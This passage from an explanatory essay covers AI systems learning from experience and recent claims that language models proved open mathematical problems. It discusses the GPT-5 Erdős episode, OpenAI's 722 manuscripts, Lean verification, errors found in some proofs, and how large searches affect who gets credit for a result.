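*Ring-Zero* uses "zero" in a similar sense. Tang and colleagues gave their pretrained model no human demonstrations of how to reason, yet it began to label its steps, check its own work and try several approaches. People do all of these things in writing, so the model may well have learned them in pretraining.

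David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton go further in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect AI systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years, with rewards based on measurements of the world. In his interview with Patel, Sutton describes this experience as a stream of sensations, actions and rewards. All the system's knowledge would be about that stream, such as what will follow a certain action, so the system could keep testing that knowledge.

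This would extend learning from results to subjects that have no answer key, though it would be slow in many of them. A computer can simulate millions of games of Go in a few days, but nobody can simulate a new cancer treatment accurately enough to replace a trial. A measurement can also be a poor substitute for what people want. Karpathy makes a similar complaint about human ratings.

### Proofs that nobody had written

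Move 37 was impressive because people would hardly ever have played it and it turned out to be good. A correct proof of an open mathematical problem would be comparable for a language model, since the model would have no existing proof to copy and mathematicians could check the result.

Anyone judging whether a model has solved an open problem first has to check that the problem was open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found existing papers with the solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

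In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company didn't name the problems, and some mathematicians complained that claims without published proofs were hard to verify.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model. IBTimes Australia reports that they cover 372 groups of related results and that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each group settled one problem, the model succeeded about 9% of the time. The manuscripts include claimed proofs of several famous conjectures. OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians on the release, but the panel has not endorsed the results.

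Computers have done much of the checking so far. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. Lean confirms that each step follows, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind. Readers have to check the arguments for the remaining results themselves.

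Some of those arguments were wrong. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

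If a model correctly proves something and nobody had already written the proof, it cannot have retrieved the proof from its training text. The proof could still combine known techniques, as most proofs by people do, and the crucial idea may have come from someone else. In September OpenAI published a claimed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians working on the problem accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

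A proof also doesn't show how many attempts preceded it. If a model has a 0.1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, 5,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one proof, and Lean can identify it. OpenAI says the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning, and Mint reports 88 hours for the Navier–Stokes solution. When the search is large, credit for the result belongs to the model, the search and the checker together. The result is still no less of a discovery, since AlphaGo also examined thousands of continuations before each move.

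Mathematicians disagree about how well the manuscripts explain their results. One told Information Age's columnist that, as an editor, he would have rejected a paper on one of his favourite problems because it was unintelligible. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other authors better. Even if it is correct, an unreadable proof is weak evidence of the ability to explain, which Hills requires for understanding.

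Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the problems, because they were so specific or their answers so contrary to what experts believed. They suggested to Scientific American that the model had posed these problems itself. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model posed its own problems at research level, as Zhao and colleagues' method does with short programs.

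All of this success is in mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and Sutton had already made an exception for mathematics. Yang's results give some evidence that the benefit can spread to other subjects. For 16 of the 20 models, the starting model nearly always finished within the limit used in training. All 16 became more reliable at physics, by about three percentage points on average, although they had trained mainly on mathematics. Unlike most mathematics problems, physics problems require deciding which effects matter, but a program can still check the answers.
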